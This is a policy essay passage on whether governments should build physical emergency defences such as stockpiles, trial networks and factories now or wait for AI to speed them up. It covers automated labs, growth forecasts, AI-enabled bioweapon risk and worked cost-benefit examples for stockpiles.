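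OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes repeated experimentation as the bottleneck in much of biology and says that automated laboratories remove it. These laboratories make it much easier to test thousands of recipes, but the project ran 480 plates in six months, fewer than three a day, and each reaction was meant to run for 20 hours. A better model might have found a good recipe after fewer rounds, but it could have shortened the reaction itself only by finding a recipe that worked sooner.

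GPT-5 also had an unusually clear target, because the cost per gram showed whether each recipe was better than the last. Most research decisions are less simple. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave newer models the records of real laboratories up to a decision and asked them what to do next. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met 41% of the grading criteria across 20 decisions. The models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, so a model may have lost marks for a different but reasonable choice.

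Researchers in chemistry and materials science used automated laboratories before the GPT-5 study. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports on robots and AI that run experiments around the clock, on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. As the title suggests, people still have to deal with breakdowns. They can fix a software fault or a wrong setting remotely, but somebody has to be in the building to replace a broken part or refill an empty bottle.

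### More ideas than experiments

Most scientists have no such laboratory. If AI gives them new ideas faster than they can run experiments, untested hypotheses pile up.

Research can speed up even as its backlog grows. Suppose a group used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test all ten. If AI raises these numbers to 15 and 12, the group tests 20% more, but its backlog grows by three a month. The group also benefits if AI helps it choose the best 12 to test. If the group chooses badly, the extra ideas are of little use and may crowd out better ones.

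Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. During an epidemic, the backlog of untested ideas would probably be worst for experiments that need rare facilities, such as the few laboratories that can infect monkeys with Ebola.

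### What different users need from the advice

The trials suggest that the same advice would have to take different forms depending on who or what carries it out.

| Who carries it out | What the advice should provide | What others still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Questions about missing facts, then one clear action | Transport and an open clinic or shelter |
| Laboratory beginner | Correct choices, demonstrations and early warning of mistakes | Equipment, materials and time to practise |
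| Clinical officer | A quick alert before the decision, with few false alarms | Tests, medicines and specialists |
| Planner | Quantities that match current stocks, vehicles and staff | Authority, money and the goods themselves |
| Automated laboratory | Complete instructions within the machines' limits | Ingredients, loading and repairs |

Experienced people can fill gaps in the advice. A clinical officer who reads "check the heart" knows how to do it, while a beginner may need to see it done. A lab robot must be given every volume and position, but a program can check these before the experiment starts. No comparable check exists for a patient's description of a headache. Advice for the public therefore needs testing with real users, even if the model has passed medical exams.

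People also need time to get used to a tool. Penda's trained officers used theirs every day, but they reliably acted on its alerts only after more than a month of repairs and coaching. Responders can spare a month during a long epidemic, but a hurricane forecast gives them only about five days. To benefit from AI advice in a storm, an emergency agency would have to introduce the tool beforehand, connect it to the agency's records of stocks and vehicles, and let staff practise with it in ordinary work.

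## Whether to build physical defences now or wait for better AI

Stockpiles, spare factories and trial networks cost money every year, and in most years nobody needs them. If AI will soon make them much faster or cheaper to build, a government could save money by waiting. But if a disaster comes first, the government cannot recover the lost time. Some of the people who forecast the fastest AI progress also want governments to stockpile now, so a belief in rapid progress does not settle the question.

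### The case for waiting

The case for waiting rests on forecasts that AI will compress decades of progress into a few years. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made an early version of this forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as gene editing, drives more than half of progress in biology, and he thinks many more talented researchers could raise that rate at least tenfold.

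Amodei expects several limits to hold AI back at first. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, people and laws change slowly, and nothing can break the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits later, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells.

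One reply in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, is that nobody can be confident that most of these limits are impossible to work around. That may be right, but a planner who postpones an order needs to know roughly when the faster method will be ready.

Other forecasts concern industrial growth. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a first phase in which AI directs human workers. More productive workers would double physical output, better-run organisations would triple it, and more people in manual jobs would double it again, for a total increase of about tenfold. Later, robots would build more robots and factories. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that physical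 output in a fully automated economy would double about once a year. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview about this method, the estimated doubling time is still roughly a year even with heavy regulation.

Forethought expects industry to lag behind software. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it is trained, but making millions of robots would take years. Robot technology also seems to improve more slowly, doubling in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

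Economists often expect much slower growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that "weak links", the tasks that machines cannot yet do well, hold back the whole economy. In one of their results, AI raises output by only 4% by 2040, according to Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, while a critic in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects at least 30%.

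| Forecast | Yearly growth | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, 2040 | 13% | 5.7 years |
| Their critic, 2040 | at least 30% | 2.6 years or less |
| Fully automated economy, no date | about 100% | about 1 year |

The disagreement is largely about whether more thinking can make up for missing physical inputs. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argued in 2025 that if AI development continues unchecked, it is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress within ten years. One of their calculations gives thinking a weight of 70% in research and physical inputs 30%. If thinking grows 10,000-fold while the laboratories stay the same, research effort grows by a factor of 10,000^0.7, or about 630. If every idea instead has to pass through the same laboratory, research effort stops growing once that laboratory is full.

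Over the months of an emergency, the chain is probably the better model. The Pfizer trial had to wait for infections no matter how many people were analysing the data. Over a decade, MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula may be more accurate, because researchers can use the extra ideas to redesign the slow steps.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows how much such forecasts depend on their assumptions. In its worked example, machines take over physical tasks about 80 years after cognitive ones. The example assumes that a physical task needs ten million times as much computing as a cognitive one, and that available computing grows by about 22% a year. If computing doubled every year instead, the gap would be 23 years.

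Even very rapid industrial growth would shorten some waits more than others. Doubling the number of transformer factories would clear the queue sooner, but each transformer would still take days to dry. A government should therefore be more willing to wait for AI where the delay comes from a shortage of factories than where it comes from a slow biological or chemical process.

### Which preparations can wait

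MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask which problems people can leave to later AI. If AI will soon be much better at finding drug candidates, they argue, paying people to search for them now has limited value. But they think people should start early if a problem may arrive before AI can solve it, if the chance to act will disappear, or if the work, such as negotiating treaties or training people, takes years however good the advice is. Although they forecast a century's progress in a decade, they want societies to stockpile advanced protective equipment and build systems for tracking new pathogens as soon as possible.

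By these tests, much of the work on vaccine design can wait because it takes only days, but ordering sterile vials cannot wait because an order takes 12 to 18 months. On the first day of an outbreak, an excellent AI adviser could find a better supplier, but it could not make up for the failure to order a year earlier.

The best reply is that lead times could fall too. MacAskill and Moorhouse say a high-tech factory usually takes one to three years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. If robots could one day build and equip a vaccine plant in ten weeks, governments would need far fewer spare plants. But the robots, materials and power supply would have to exist before the emergency, and regulators would need a way to approve the plant just as quickly. A government that counts on all this is relying on someone else to make the physical preparations by an unknown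 date.

### A threat that may arrive first

AI could also make emergencies more likely by helping people build biological weapons. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments cannot keep an AI ability out of reach for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. She calls the time between when an ability first appears in the most advanced models and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Governments should use this time to stockpile protective equipment, screen DNA orders, improve disease monitoring and develop drugs that work against many viruses.

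The buffer may be shorter than the time it takes to make protective equipment. Suppose the most advanced model shows a dangerous ability today and freely available models match it in six months. If a government orders reusable respirators today and they take a year to make, they will arrive six months too late. To have them in time, the government would have to order them at least six months before the most advanced model shows the ability.

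Estimates of the buffer differ. Toner writes that it often takes only a couple of years before a good home computer can do what once needed a world-class computing cluster. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the gap between the most advanced abilities and those publicly available at a few months at most. A government could wait for a demonstration before ordering vials if it had two years, but not if it had only a few months.

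Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the release of some models and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, but warns that the buffer may still be too short. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026), who works at RAND, wants several layers of defence in place before the danger is proven. Guerra told Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

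Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, go further and argue that AI helps attackers much faster than it helps defenders. They write for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on biosecurity and funds people who start projects in the field. In their view, AI design tools and laboratory assistance may improve as quickly as computing has, but the physical infrastructure for defence will not.

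But attackers also face physical obstacles. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make each of these harder to get. Most beginners in the eight-week laboratory trial failed even with AI, though newer models give better advice.

But a defender has to protect millions of people, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI because every link has to work, but may speed up the risks because breaking one link can do great damage. Scharfman and Strahle's argument is therefore more convincing for skilled groups with a laboratory than for beginners.

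### Institutions that move slowly

Kapoor and Narayanan think institutions largely determine how fast AI brings benefits. Companies have to build products, organisations have to change how they work, and regulators have to adapt, but an attacker can skip most of this. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of relying mainly on restricting access to AI.

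They also suggest why this has not happened. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and companies to work together for years, and American policymaking gives people many chances to block a decision. By contrast, restricting AI companies may take only one order from the president. On this view, a country that waits for better AI may end up with excellent plans but institutions that are just as slow to act on them.

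AI can also reduce institutions' paperwork by helping to draft rules, compare bids and find legal obstacles, but it could not have made an organisation agree to sponsor the Ebola vaccine trial.

Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, suggests choosing defences that do not depend on wise politicians: vaccine libraries, a trust fund, wastewater monitoring and deliberate-infection trials planned in advance. He argues that none is very expensive or needs much continued attention. That is probably too optimistic about the physical measures, because stored doses expire and monitoring needs people to collect and test samples every week. But a fund that pays out automatically, or a trial protocol that regulators have already reviewed, would leave fewer decisions to make during a crisis.

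### Two sets of proposals from August 2026

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, at Harvard's Belfer Center, call their strategy "deterrence by resilience". They want to make attackers less confident that a biological weapon would work, spread or bring any advantage. Many of their proposals concern prevention, such as safety tests for AI models and screening of DNA orders. Others would prepare the physical response:

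| Proposal | Delay it could shorten |
|---|---|
| National monitoring of wastewater and pathogen genomes | Noticing an outbreak |
| Early-warning fund with automatic emergency payments | Waiting for a vote on money |
| Standing trial contracts with major hospitals | Negotiating with each trial site |
| Reserved laboratory, computing and factory capacity | Finding a manufacturer |
| Protective equipment, tests, treatments and prototype vaccines | Developing and making the first products |

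It is hard to know how much this would deter attackers. A state might abandon an attack that its rival could easily withstand, but a group that only wants to kill people might go ahead anyway. To be deterred, attackers would also have to know about the defences and believe they work. The case for most of these measures does not depend on deterrence, though, because they would also help against natural outbreaks.

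In June 2026, CEPI, RAND and Brown University's Pandemic Center ran an exercise in Kuala Lumpur to find out what defence and health officials would pay for together. Senior officials from four continents worked through a fictional outbreak, using a limited number of tokens to buy capabilities described on cards. Beforehand, the researchers reviewed published documents and interviewed 11 experts.

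Both groups gave the highest priority to funding agreed before an emergency. It would pay for vaccine research, trial doses and large-scale manufacturing before anyone knew whether a vaccine worked. Officials also wanted national regulators to agree on a shorter review for products that a trusted authority had already approved for emergency use. Written agreements were another priority. They would set out when armed forces would lend transport, laboratories or medical staff, and when civilian hospitals would help them in return.

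Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues conclude that the main barriers are "often operational rather than technical". Many of the necessary laboratories, aircraft and factories already exist, but governments have not funded them, connected them or practised with them well enough to use them quickly. The Ebola outbreak supports this conclusion, since the Oxford vaccine doses were ready months before the efficacy trial could use them.

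The exercise is limited as evidence because the researchers chose the participants and wrote most of the options in advance. The officials also favoured what seemed feasible, so a low ranking does not mean an option is unimportant. For example, they gave low priority to sharing pathogen data between armies and health agencies in near real time, partly because some thought it unrealistic in the present political climate. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues list protective equipment among the things that still have no clear institutional funder.

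Operational barriers strengthen the case for starting some work now. A transport agreement or a shared trial contract costs little compared with a factory, and better AI is unlikely to make it worthless. Officials have to rehearse and update these agreements, but they don't have to replace them every five years, as they do with respirators.

CEPI, which commissioned the exercise, says its next strategy needs $3.6 billion, of which it has $1.1 billion. Modelling it cites suggests that a COVID-19 vaccine within 100 days would have avoided $1.4 trillion in lost productivity and $63 billion in hospital costs. The strategy would pay for itself if it raised the chance of avoiding one such loss by about 0.25 percentage points (3.6/1,463). The real threshold is higher because other organisations would also have to pay for factories, trials and delivery.

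### What a stockpile is worth

The rule for acting on a storm forecast also works for stockpiles. A stockpile is worth buying if

yearly probability of needing it × loss it would avoid > yearly cost.

This example uses invented round numbers and leaves out interest. A government can buy protective goods for $1 billion. They last five years, and storage and testing cost $50 million a year, so the total cost is $250 million a year. The chance of an emergency that requires them is 1% a year. Without a stockpile, the country would wait ten months for factories to deliver, and each month without the goods would cost it $4 billion, so the stockpile would avoid a loss of $40 billion in an emergency.

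| Case | Yearly probability | Loss avoided | Expected yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Net yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 1% | $40bn | $400m | $250m | +$150m |
| AI halves the lead time | 1% | $20bn | $200m | $250m | −$50m |
| AI doubles the probability | 2% | $40bn | $800m | $250m | +$550m |
| AI does both | 2% | $20bn | $400m | $250m | +$150m |
| AI halves the lead time, and the government halves the stock | 1% | $20bn | $200m | $125m | +$75m |
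| AI halves the lead time, but all the harm comes in the first four months | 1% | $40bn | $400m | $250m | +$150m |

If AI halves the lead time, the original stockpile is no longer worth its cost, which favours waiting. But if AI also doubles the probability of an emergency, the two effects cancel. Someone who expects AI to transform both industry and biological weapons therefore has no clear reason to cut the stockpile.

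A country that has to wait five months instead of ten needs half as many disposable goods, so it can halve its stock of them. Halving the stock works less well for reusable masks, because each worker needs one in either case.

The last row matters most for a very fast outbreak. If all the harm comes within four months, cutting a factory's delivery time from ten months to five doesn't help. In RAND's fast scenario, AI would have to shorten the lead time to a few weeks before it could replace the stockpile.

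### Goods that turn out to be wrong, old or outdated

The example assumes that the goods suit the emergency. If there is only a 50% chance that they do, the expected benefit falls from $400 million to $200 million, and the stockpile is no longer worth its cost. It breaks even at a 62.5% chance. Goods can also partly suit an emergency, as Ervebo did in the 2026 Ebola outbreak.

Goods that work against many threats are therefore worth more than their benefit against any one threat. Suppose there are five possible diseases, each with a 0.2% chance of causing an emergency in a given year. A perfect stockpile against one of them has an expected benefit of $80 million a year, far below its $250 million cost. A stockpile that prevents only 70% of the loss but works against all five has an expected benefit of $280 million a year. Respirators come close to providing this broad protection against airborne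 diseases, though they do nothing against mosquito-borne ones.

Governments that store empty vials, filter material and prototype vaccines can choose the final product once they know the threat. But someone still has to finish it during the emergency, so these stocks suit slow outbreaks better than fast ones.

Goods bought now will usually still work if better technology arrives. Suppose the government in the example knows that AI will halve the price of the goods in three years. Waiting until then would save $950 million over the next five years, but it would leave the country unprotected for three years, at an expected loss of $1.2 billion, so the government should buy now. If the price were to halve in one year instead, waiting would save $650 million at an expected loss of $400 million, so the government should wait. The break-even point is two years. Few governments can be confident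 about whether the price will halve within that time, because forecasts of when AI will transform industry differ by decades.

A government can reduce this risk by buying a fifth of the goods each year. The stock then expires gradually, and each new purchase can use the latest design. But the country has only a fifth of the protection in the first year, and a budget cut can interrupt the cycle.

Such cuts are common. Funding for US state public health laboratories rose from about $20 million in 2001 to $200 million in 2003, after the anthrax letters, then fell to about $70 million by 2008, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. A government that expects similar cuts has a reason to prefer durable goods, such as reusable masks, and to set aside money for replacements when it makes the first purchase.
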